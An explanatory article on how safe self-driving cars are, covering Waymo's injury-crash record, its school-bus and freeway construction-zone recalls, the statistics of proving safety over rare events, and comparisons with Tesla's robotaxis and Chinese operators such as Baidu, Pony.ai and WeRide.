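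The results have been steady as the miles have increased. An earlier study by Waymo's researchers, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reported 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at junctions. Junction crashes are a leading cause of serious injury and often involve somebody running a red light or failing to give way.

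Several features of the comparison favour Waymo. It chooses when and where its cars drive, and can take them off the road in a storm that human drivers have to get through. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so beating it does not prove that the software drives better than a careful driver. A human-driven car also always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, while nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were in empty cars. The effect of empty cars is probably small, since Waymo found the same 82 percent reduction in crashes that set off an airbag.

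Waymo explains that the human benchmark covers only ordinary streets, so the analysis cannot show how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways. The analysis also leaves out the nine areas that opened in 2026, where the software has had less exposure to unusual local conditions.

Waymo does the analysis itself, but it publishes its data and methods, and crash reporting to the federal government limits how much it could hide. Some safety advocates consider the data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). Still, none of these faults looks big enough to account for a fivefold difference in injury crashes. On city streets in these five areas, Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

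### School buses

Crash counts leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars often stopped correctly but then set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop sign. The company described the fault in a recall notice of 10 December 2025, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

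A recall of this kind is usually a software update that doesn't require a garage visit. Every affected car already had the update by the date of the notice.

The update does not seem to have solved the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into whether it had failed. Most of the known violations took place after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal investigators are separately examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

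The violations are awkward for Waymo because the rule is clear, learner drivers know it, and the buses are easy to see. The cars evidently recognised the buses, since they stopped for them, but they misjudged when they could go again.

### The freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, after years of testing on freeways. Within six months, its cars were driving into roadworks.

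The first cases came in Phoenix. On 11 April 2026 a car drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone, and cars did so five more times on 19 April, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving there while it worked on a fix. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure. Waymo stopped all freeway driving the next day, according to American Bazaar (2026).

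Waymo gave NHTSA two reasons why its cars had entered closed lanes in freeway construction zones. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone. At other times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", meaning that the car entered the closed lane to avoid another danger and could then continue at speed.

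Stopping is also more dangerous on a freeway. When a Waymo's software can't resolve a situation on a city street, the car can stop and wait for advice, though this annoys the drivers behind it. Stopping in a freeway lane could cause a serious crash, so the software has to make the right decision while moving at 60 mph or more.

The company began installing new software on 16 June, according to a copy of the recall entry, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The update was meant to help the cars detect and avoid construction zones. Freeway rides resumed gradually from the end of July, after a break of more than two months. Hubbard thinks the break partly explains why Waymo's rides in California fell from 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 a week in July and August.

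Even after the fix, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to Rivers. Three of the cars drove into the same closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind police who were slowing all the traffic, known as a traffic break, and briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass them. A video of the incident spread widely.

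None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, but people work on foot in construction zones. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, its second freeway halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

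On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One covered how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The company had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November. The other recall covered the closed freeway lanes. Waymo still had no permanent remedy for that problem at the end of the month, and for now it keeps its cars off freeways.

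Waymo had handled floods the same way that spring. On faster roads, its cars could slow down for a flooded lane but fail to stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While engineers worked on a lasting repair, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. Limiting the conditions in which the cars can drive protects people immediately, but it also removes some of what the system had seemed able to do.

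California will lift its freeway ban when Waymo shows it has corrected the fault. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company must show its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Meanwhile, Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

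## Why do the last failures take so long to remove?

Rare failures delay driverless cars because a company has to find and correct the faults that could cause serious harm, and also prove that its cars on the road rarely cause such harm. The number of miles needed for statistical proof is easy to calculate. The time needed to correct the faults is much less certain, because it depends on how many kinds of odd situations occur on the roads and how well the software handles new ones.

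### How many miles would prove a car safe?

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If a self-driving car's true rate is F deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, which is very nearly e^(−nF). A car with a rate of one death per 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of driving its first 100 million miles without a death, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the car is safe.

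If a car fails F times per mile on average, its chance of driving n miles without a failure drops to 5 percent once nF reaches about 3. A company with n failure-free miles can therefore be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n per mile. Cruise, for example, drove five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, which ruled out only rates above about one injured pedestrian per 1.7 million miles.

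In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years. A thousand cars would need 15 months, and ten thousand would need less than seven weeks. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in under a year and a half.

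Safety is easiest to demonstrate with a clean record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to support more demanding claims, for injuries and crashes as well as deaths.

| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
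| The rate is known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 percent lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent takes so many miles because the company would have to count about 96 deaths. If its car were 20 percent safer, the company would need 11 billion miles to have a four-in-five chance of proving it, and 215 billion if the car were only 5 percent safer.

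Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles when the car is much safer. One death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. If Waymo's cars reduce deaths by 82 percent, the same as their reduction in injury crashes, they have roughly a four-in-five chance of driving 435 million miles with no more than one death. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would reach that total in the spring of 2027. But the human death rate used here covers all American roads, and a fair test would use the rate on the streets where Waymo drives.

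Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and Waymo had not done so when it launched near Phoenix in 2020. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) reported that Waymo claimed to have driven 20 million miles, less than a tenth of the distance needed for statistical proof. Waymo has collected most of its evidence since then, while carrying members of the public.

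*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty about safety, but that this uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify. The paper suggests that a company should release its cars once testing and careful engineering give it good reason to expect them to be safe, then investigate every near miss and correct the cause without waiting for deaths to accumulate.

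### Why updates weaken the evidence

A safety record applies only to the version of the software that produced it. In 2017 three researchers at the driver-assistance firm Mobileye wanted cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, and estimated that demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles of driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argued that the testing would have to start again if engineers then changed a single line of the planning software, because the change might have introduced a new failure. They were promoting their own mathematical safety rules as an alternative to counting miles, but Jackson and colleagues, who worked mainly at MIT, made the same objection.

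Taken literally, this rule would discard every old mile after the smallest change. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) describes a way to count some of the earlier evidence. It represents a tester's belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, updated after each test. If the tester judges that 200 million clean miles with the old software are worth 100 million with the new, only 175 million remain. The tester must still decide how much to discount the old miles, and the discount should be larger after a change of sensors than after a small correction.

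Waymo's results suggest that its updates have not often made the cars much worse. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 percent after 170 million miles of driving and the same after 270 million. But an overall figure can hide a new fault that is rare but deadly. Suppose an update caused one death every 20 million miles, about five times the human rate. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would drive for five weeks on average before the first death.

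### What simulation and minor crashes can show

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of miles of simulated driving. The simplest simulation replays a recording, so the other cars follow their original paths whatever the software does. Waymo prefers simulations in which other road users react. If the simulated Waymo brakes for a car that cuts across three lanes, the traffic behind it brakes too. Engineers can repeat such an event thousands of times with small variations, while a real car might drive for years before encountering one.

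This makes simulation very good at finding failures but weaker at proving that none remain. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one version's crash rate almost perfectly. Engineers then release a new version that very occasionally does something odd, which confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulated drivers aren't confused in the same way, the simulator will miss the fault. Checking whether it reproduces such rare reactions would take as much real driving as testing the car itself. Waymo accepts that nothing can replace driverless miles, because they reveal situations that simulations and human supervisors can hide.

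Companies can get results sooner by counting less serious crashes. In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles were enough for Waymo to find statistically significant reductions of 86 percent in injury crashes and 94 percent in crashes that set off an airbag. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance, too few to compare. An independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

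Minor crashes are a good guide to deaths only if both fall at similar rates, and Waymo's data suggest they may not. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 12 collisions that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 241. For rear-end collisions, the figures were 34 and 57. A single percentage for all crashes averages these very different results. Deaths will fall by more than that average if most of them come from types of crash that the software handles well, and by less otherwise.

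### A model of the long tail

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of road situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Koopman and Wagner give the example of a company that has collected 100 million miles of data. It will have missed many of the kinds of event that each happen about once in 100 million miles, and there are so many of these that its cars will meet one of them much more often than that.

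A simple model shows how slowly such surprises run out. We rank every kind of situation from most to least common and assume that the k-th kind occurs at a rate proportional to k^(−s). A larger s makes the rates fall faster, and s must be greater than 1 for the total rate to be finite. If s is 2, the tenth most common kind occurs a hundredth as often as the most common.

After n miles, the cars have probably met every kind of situation that occurs more often than once in n miles, which covers the kinds with ranks up to about n^(1/s). The rarer kinds are still to come, at a combined rate proportional to n^(−(1−1/s)). With s = 2, driving a hundred times as many miles introduces the cars to ten times as many kinds of situation, and the rate at which they meet new kinds falls to a tenth.

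If the most common kind of failure occurs once a mile, for example, the cars still encounter a new kind about every 1,100 miles after a million miles of driving, and about every 11,000 miles after 100 million.

| s | Rate of unseen situations falls as | Miles needed to cut it tenfold | Time, if total miles double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many | 10 years |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as many | 6.6 years |
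| 3 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times as many | 5 years |

Nobody has measured s for driving, so the table shows only how much depends on it. Reliability engineers use a similar formula, in which the failure rate falls as a power of the distance tested. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, applies it to self-driving cars with exponents of 0.3 to 0.5. An exponent of 0.5 corresponds to s = 2. Perrone runs a robotics company and wrote the paper with help from AI tools. He estimates that reaching one death per 100 million miles would take 4 trillion miles with an exponent of 0.5, and about a billion trillion with 0.3.

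His example assumes a high initial failure rate, which Waymo's record contradicts. Even with the better exponent, his formula gives one death every 820,000 miles after 270 million miles of driving. Adding 20 billion simulated miles would only improve that to one every 7 million miles. Yet Waymo's cars had about three crashes causing serious injury or death in 220 million miles.

### What the long-tail model leaves out

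The most important thing the model leaves out is generalisation, the ability to handle a new situation because it resembles familiar ones. A driver who has never seen a sofa in the road still knows to avoid it. In the model, the car learns each kind of situation separately and fails the first time it meets one.

Suppose instead that the software can cope with nine in ten of the situations it has never met. Its failure rate is then a tenth of what the model predicts, which with s = 2 is the same reduction as driving 100 times as far would bring. But unless the software gets better at generalising as it learns, the failure rate still falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the miles driven. Waymo is trying to improve generalisation partly with a vision-language model, an AI system trained on images and text, which can help the driving software interpret things such as a police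 officer's hand signals.

In the model, one encounter is enough to fix a fault for good, which is too optimistic. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after updates meant to prevent it. Roads also change, new cities bring unfamiliar situations, and an update can break something that used to work.

It overstates the consequences of a surprise. Most unfamiliar situations are harmless, and on a city street a car that can't handle one can often slow down or stop and request remote assistance. The company can also avoid some rare situations by shrinking the operational domain, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways.

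### Does every nine cost the same?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explains the delay more simply. In about 2014 a friend at Google's project gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. He now calls what followed a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 percent of the time has three. He says each nine takes the same amount of work. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

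Karpathy did not define success, which could mean a trip without an intervention, a mile without a mistake or a year without a crash. Each measure would give a different number of nines. Measured by deaths per mile, human drivers are at almost eight nines, since they drive 99.9999989 percent of miles without a death.

The long-tail model is less encouraging. With s = 2, each further nine of reliability takes a hundred times as many miles as the one before, and engineers must fix ten times as many kinds of situation. Their work per nine could stay constant only if their tools improved enough for each correction to cover ten times as many kinds as before.

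Each nine can take the same time as the last, even though it requires more work, if the fleet grows fast enough. Waymo went from one million driverless miles in early 2023 to 270 million in June 2026. With s = 2, this would cut unseen situations by a factor of about 16, or a little over one nine in three and a half years. By the same calculation, the next nine would take 27 billion miles. Driving that far would take more than a century at the mid-2026 rate, or about 27 years with the 20,000 cars Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027. These estimates are probably far too high because they leave out generalisation, but they show how much Karpathy's steady march depends on continued growth.

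Rare events are also hard to learn from. Today's self-driving cars rely heavily on neural networks, software that learns by averaging small corrections from many examples. In almost all driving nothing dangerous happens, so most examples contain no information about avoiding crashes and only add noise to the average. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, calculate that if one example in a million is critical, and the individual corrections are about the same size in critical and ordinary examples, the variance of the average is at least a million times greater than if the network used the critical examples alone. The network would then need at least a million times as much data to learn equally precisely.

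To fix these failures, engineers can train the network on critical examples, but they first have to identify them. Crashes are not enough, because the network also needs near misses to learn which actions prevented a crash. Much of a recording that ends in a crash may also be ordinary driving, with only the last few seconds useful for training.

Liu and Feng expect the effort of dealing with a situation to rise significantly as it becomes rarer, while Karpathy expects it to stay constant. In 2022 they also judged that self-driving cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers. Given Waymo's later results, that judgement no longer holds for its cars on city streets, so rarity has slowed progress there but hasn't stopped it.

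### What the driving records show

California's disengagement reports are one way to test these ideas. Google's cars had about one disengagement every 1,240 miles in 2014 and 2015. For 2021, Liu and Feng put the rate for self-driving cars in the state at about one every 50,000 miles. The distance between disengagements grew fortyfold in a little over six years, doubling about every 14 months. At that rate, each additional nine of reliability, a tenfold improvement, took nearly four years.

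This is slower than Karpathy's estimate for Tesla and faster than the 6.6 years in the model, but the comparison is very rough because the first figure covers one company and the second covers several. The reports also don't cover equally difficult driving each year. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a company can collect miles without disengagements by testing on quiet roads, and that the cases safety drivers catch may be a poor guide to the rarest and most difficult ones. Jackson and colleagues add that some disengagements are unrelated to safety.

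Disengagement statistics also become less useful as the cars improve. Once a company removes its safety drivers, nobody is in the car to take over, so its most reliable miles drop out of the statistics. The remaining disengagements come from new vehicles, new software and new places.

Injury crashes are a better measure for driverless cars, and they do not show the steady decline that either account might suggest. The model with s = 2 predicts that unseen situations become about a fifth less common between 170 million and 270 million miles, but Waymo's reduction in injury crashes did not change over that distance.

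One likely reason is that many of the remaining crashes have little to do with unfamiliar situations. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused, and better software can do only so much to prevent someone from rear-ending a stationary Waymo. The driving also became harder as Waymo added airports and connected its service areas around San Francisco. The software may therefore have improved even though the crash rate stayed the same.

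A large fleet finds rare situations quickly. Something that happens once in a million miles might happen to a human driver once in a lifetime. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, so they meet it about four times a week. After 270 million miles, the chance that they have met a given situation is 93 percent if it occurs once in 100 million miles, but only 24 percent if it occurs once in a billion.

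### Do larger networks and more data remove the failures?

If driving software improves predictably with more computing and more data, a company could buy part of the remaining progress. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo tested whether it does in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They trained 84 neural networks of different sizes on recordings of 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, about 5.6 million miles. Each network received five seconds of a traffic scene and had to predict how the road users in it would move over the next 11 seconds.

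The prediction error fell as a power law of the computing used in training, so each tenfold increase in computing reduced it by roughly the same proportion. But the improvement slowed slightly at the largest amounts of computing. The team got a much better fit with the formula L(C) = aC^b + L∞, where C is the amount of computing, b is negative and L∞ is an error that no amount of computing removes.

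The researchers then gave the networks a route and let them drive in a simulator. They counted a failure when a network caused a collision, or got much farther or less far along the route than the human driver had. These failures also fell as a power law of computing, towards a floor. This matters because a network that predicts recorded traffic well can still drive badly. A small mistake puts it in a position the human driver never reached, and further mistakes can follow.

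Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best number of training examples for a given amount of computing, C, grows as C^0.44, so making good use of ten times as many examples takes about 190 times as much computing. But the best networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing, which makes them easier to run in a car.

The floor does not necessarily mean that some crashes are unavoidable. People are partly unpredictable, so no network could forecast every movement, but a car can leave a cyclist enough room without knowing exactly what the cyclist will do. The researchers also suspected limits in their own study, such as overlapping examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the networks. The computing budgets they tested varied by only a little more than a hundredfold, too narrow a range to show where the improvement ends.

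Two studies outside Waymo found earlier limits. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that networks matched recorded driving better as data was added, closely following a power law, but that their driving in a simulator did not keep improving indefinitely. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), networks trained to copy recorded drivers levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. Waymo's team used almost 60 million half-minute recordings, about 3,000 times as many, and its networks were still improving. The early plateau probably reflects the particular networks and training method more than a limit on what networks can learn from driving data.

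None of these studies measured the rarest failures directly. An average over many scenes mostly reflects common situations. The Waymo team's simulator test used scenes chosen for interest and variety, but it counted slow progress as a failure alongside collisions. Even 5.6 million miles, if chosen at random, would more likely than not include no example of a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles. Waymo's fleet now meets such a situation every two or three weeks, but because nobody is at the wheel, the recording contains no human response for the software to copy.

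## Did other methods, more data or a later start shorten the road?

Tesla's customers sit at the wheel while the car drives and take over when it goes wrong, which gives Tesla human examples that Waymo's empty cars cannot record. Tesla also uses no lidar or detailed maps, so its method is the clearest alternative to Waymo's. China's three main operators use much the same sensors as Waymo but started four to eight years later, so their records are a better guide than Tesla's to how much starting later helped.

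### How Tesla's method works

Tesla's cars use about eight cameras and no lidar. A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled, so the software must estimate distances from the size of objects, which objects block others, and how things shift as the car moves. If the software compares two views taken b metres apart, and each direction is wrong by about ε radians, the error in an object's distance Z is roughly Z²ε/b, so an object twice as far away has four times the error. Lidar is usually accurate to within a few centimetres, and it works in the dark.

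Musk's argument for cameras is that people drive with their eyes. That shows the pictures contain enough information for a human brain, but a car's computer may not be able to extract it as reliably. A robotaxi company also needs its cars to drive better than an average driver.

Tesla also organises its software differently from Boss, which had separate programs for each part of the task, connected by rules that engineers wrote. In early 2024 Tesla gave its customers a version of Full Self-Driving in which one large neural network turns camera images into driving commands. Tesla trains the network on recordings of good human driving, repeatedly adjusting it so that its commands come closer to what the driver did.

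With a network trained this way, engineers do not have to foresee every kind of object. Uber's designers overlooked people crossing outside a crosswalk, but a network that has seen thousands of drivers slow down for such people can learn to do the same without a rule. When the network makes a mistake, however, engineers have no faulty rule to correct, so they have to find more examples of the situation and retrain it, which may change how it behaves in other situations.

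Tesla collects the examples from its customers' cars. The cars drive far too much for Tesla to store all the data, so onboard software picks out moments that are likely to be useful, such as when the driver takes over or brakes hard. Engineers can also set the software to collect more recordings of one kind of event. This partly overcomes the problem of rarity that Liu and Feng described.

Tesla hoped to save money in several ways. It did without lidar. A good roof-mounted unit cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2016, when Tesla began fitting every new car with the hardware it said full autonomy would need. Cars that need no centimetre-accurate map can in principle drive in a new city without months of preparation. Tesla's customers also do the work of safety drivers without wages, and many of them pay for the software they supervise. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reported 1.74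 million active subscriptions to it in the third quarter of 2026, 67 percent more than a year earlier.

Tesla customers had driven more than six billion miles with the supervised software by October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). That is about 22 times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. In the long-tail model with s = 2, this difference in mileage would make unseen situations almost five times rarer.

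The savings come with a risk to customers and the people around them, since people supervising a car may stop watching the road, as Google's employees did. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, found 950 crashes in NHTSA's data for January to September 2026 in which an airbag went off in a Tesla using driver assistance. That was about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, while subscriptions rose much more slowly. Crashes may have risen partly because customers now use the software more in cities, where driving is harder. The count does not show who was at fault. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found three further deaths in federal records, but redactions in those records limit what outsiders can learn.

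### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's Austin service began with about a dozen Model Ys, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025), which also covered the regulator's questions about traffic violations in the first days. Tesla's driverless service dates from 22 January 2026, when the company gradually began taking the employees who monitored the cars out of the front seat. Seven months later, Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them.

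In July 2026 Tesla launched the service in three cities in Florida. On 3 September it began running its Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Cybercabs were also carrying passengers in Dallas by 2 December and were due to start in Miami on 10 December. Kothari put the whole fleet at more than 1,300 cars, using a website that relies partly on public sightings. He noted that most of the cars work in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser. Tesla cannot offer paid driverless rides in California.

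The number of Cybercabs on the road is less certain. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, found that riders had logged only 518 of the cars on the state's register. Tesla had added 285 of the 1,107 in a single day, three days before the article appeared, so many of those may not have entered service yet. Excluding those 285, riders had logged about 63 percent of the cars.

Tesla's driverless mileage grew very quickly from a low base. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports 380,000 miles in late July and more than a million by 3 September. The total was close to two million by the end of that month. Tesla reached its first million a little over seven months after opening to the public without safety drivers. Waymo took more than two years from the same point, reporting its first million in February 2023.

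On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari could not establish whether this included supervised rides or earlier testing, but it probably did. To get from two million driverless miles to ten million in nine weeks, the fleet would have had to increase its weekly distance by about 20 percent every week. By early December it would have been driving about 1.7 million miles a week, or 180 miles a day for each of the 1,300 cars, compared with an average of about 140 for Waymo's cars.

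#### Crashes

Motorhead counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in reports to NHTSA from July 2025 to September 2026. A monitor was on board in 19, and the other 24 involved driverless cars. Those 24 crashes over nearly two million miles amount to about 12 per million miles, twice the 6.0 per million in Waymo's latest California filings. The comparison is rough because NHTSA and California have different reporting rules.

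The mileage figures suggest that the driverless cars' crashes grew more slowly than their miles, although Motorhead argued that crashes were growing faster. The cars had three crashes a month from May to July, or nine in roughly their first 380,000 miles, which is about 24 per million miles. In August and September they had 15 crashes in about 1.6 million miles, or 9 per million. With so few crashes, the remaining difference from Waymo could be chance.

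Most of the crashes were minor. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight involving Cybercabs, four of them driverless. One car hit a pothole at 5 mph, and another went across the pavement and down the kerb at 3 mph. In a more serious case, a Cybercab under human supervision collided with another car in Florida at 53 mph. Serious injuries are so far too rare to compare. Even at the rate of average human drivers in Waymo's cities, two million miles would bring only seven or eight crashes with any injury. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* contains one of the few injury reports for the robotaxis. The car drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, and a passenger later reported seeking medical care.

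Five of the 43 crashes are more revealing, because a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. In four of them, the car had already stopped or could not go on by itself. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports filed by Waymo and Zoox since 2021. Remote driving after the car has stopped safely does not rule out Level 4, but it makes a person responsible for the steering and brakes again, over a mobile connection with some delay. It also occupies that person completely, whereas a Waymo helper can respond to one car's request for help and move on to the next.

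Tesla's cars have driven far more miles than Waymo's, but Tesla does not yet have a lower crash rate. One explanation is that the network learns less from a mile driven by a customer than the long-tail model assumes. For the network to learn from an unusual event, the car has to detect it, save the recording and send it, and the customer has to have reacted well. Supervised miles also don't prove that the cars can drive unsupervised, because the person at the wheel prevents many of the failures that engineers would need to count.

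### The Chinese operators

Baidu, the Chinese search company, began self-driving research in 2013 and runs its taxis under the name Apollo Go. In August 2022, less than two years after Waymo opened its service near Phoenix, the cities of Wuhan and Chongqing allowed Baidu to charge for rides with no staff in the car. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reported that Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October 2026, including some where it only tests. It doubled its fleet in Dubai during the third quarter, and its driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170 percent from the previous quarter. In London its cars still have staff on board, and Baidu and its partner Lyft hope to open the service to the public in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026).

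Apollo Go's cars drove themselves about 34 million km (21 million miles) in the third quarter, and Waymo's drove about 50 million miles in the second. Their cumulative totals aren't directly comparable, because Apollo Go's 390 million km (about 240 million miles) includes all automated driving, while Waymo's 270 million miles includes only those without a driver.

Pony.ai and WeRide are smaller companies, founded in 2016 and 2017 by engineers who had worked at Baidu. Both sell shares in New York and Hong Kong, so they publish more about this business than Baidu does. Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) puts its fleet at 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and its year-end target at 3,500. In Guangzhou, it has joined two service areas into one of more than 1,000 square km (about 390 square miles), slightly larger than any single area Waymo served that month. Pony.ai also runs driverless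 taxis to Shenzhen's airport, has permission for new driverless cars in part of Shanghai, and in September began driverless trips for invited passengers in Zagreb.

WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East, according to its *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its cars in China averaged 21 rides a day each, close to the average of about 24 for Waymo's cars in California in September, so the Chinese fleets are in regular use. More than 90 percent of WeRide's robotaxi revenue came from abroad, where fares are higher. It has licences in nine countries, now including Spain, where it was still mapping the Madrid area in September.

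Neither company makes a profit. In 2022, when funding for self-driving was scarce, Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, emailed all staff that the first goal was to survive, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). For several years Pony.ai relied on hauling freight and selling technology, and robotaxis brought in less than a tenth of its revenue in 2024. It now earns more from each taxi in Guangzhou and Shenzhen than that taxi costs to run, but not enough to pay for research and expansion.

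#### How safe are they?

At a business summit in November 2026, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, claimed that driverless taxis had a safety record about ten times better than human drivers', according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). Outsiders cannot check that figure as they can Waymo's, because China has no public crash register comparable to NHTSA's.

Insurance prices offer a partial check. Pony.ai says that insuring one of its latest taxis now costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025. Insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk, so their prices are better evidence than a speech, but the low price may also reflect a large customer's bargaining power. It suggests that claims are well below those for ordinary taxis, though the price difference is less than tenfold.

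The known failures have been less serious than Uber's or Cruise's. In October 2021 one of Pony.ai's driverless test cars hit a road divider and a sign in Fremont, California, and the state suspended the company's permit for driverless tests. In August 2025 an Apollo Go taxi carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, and people nearby helped the passenger out. A barrier round a hole in the road is an ordinary hazard for a human driver. Waymo's cars also had trouble with roadworks a few months later.

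### Zoox and Wayve

Zoox, founded in California in 2014, designed its own vehicle instead of adapting one. The small carriage has no driver's seat, its passengers face each other, and it has lidar, radar and cameras at every corner. Co-founder Jesse Levinson had worked on Junior, Stanford's entry in the 2007 race. Amazon bought the company in 2020 for a reported $1.2 billion. Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, eleven years after it started, and now has permission to charge for driverless rides in California. Building a new vehicle required more engineering and a long argument over federal rules written for cars with steering wheels, so the eleven years are a poor measure of Zoox's driving software.

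The British company Wayve takes an approach closer to Tesla's. Since 2017 it has trained neural networks to make driving decisions from sensor data without detailed maps, but it lets carmakers add radar and lidar. It raised more than $1 billion in a 2024 round led by SoftBank. Its London taxis began with drivers on board, and it has yet to open a driverless service.

### Did the late starters need less time or money?

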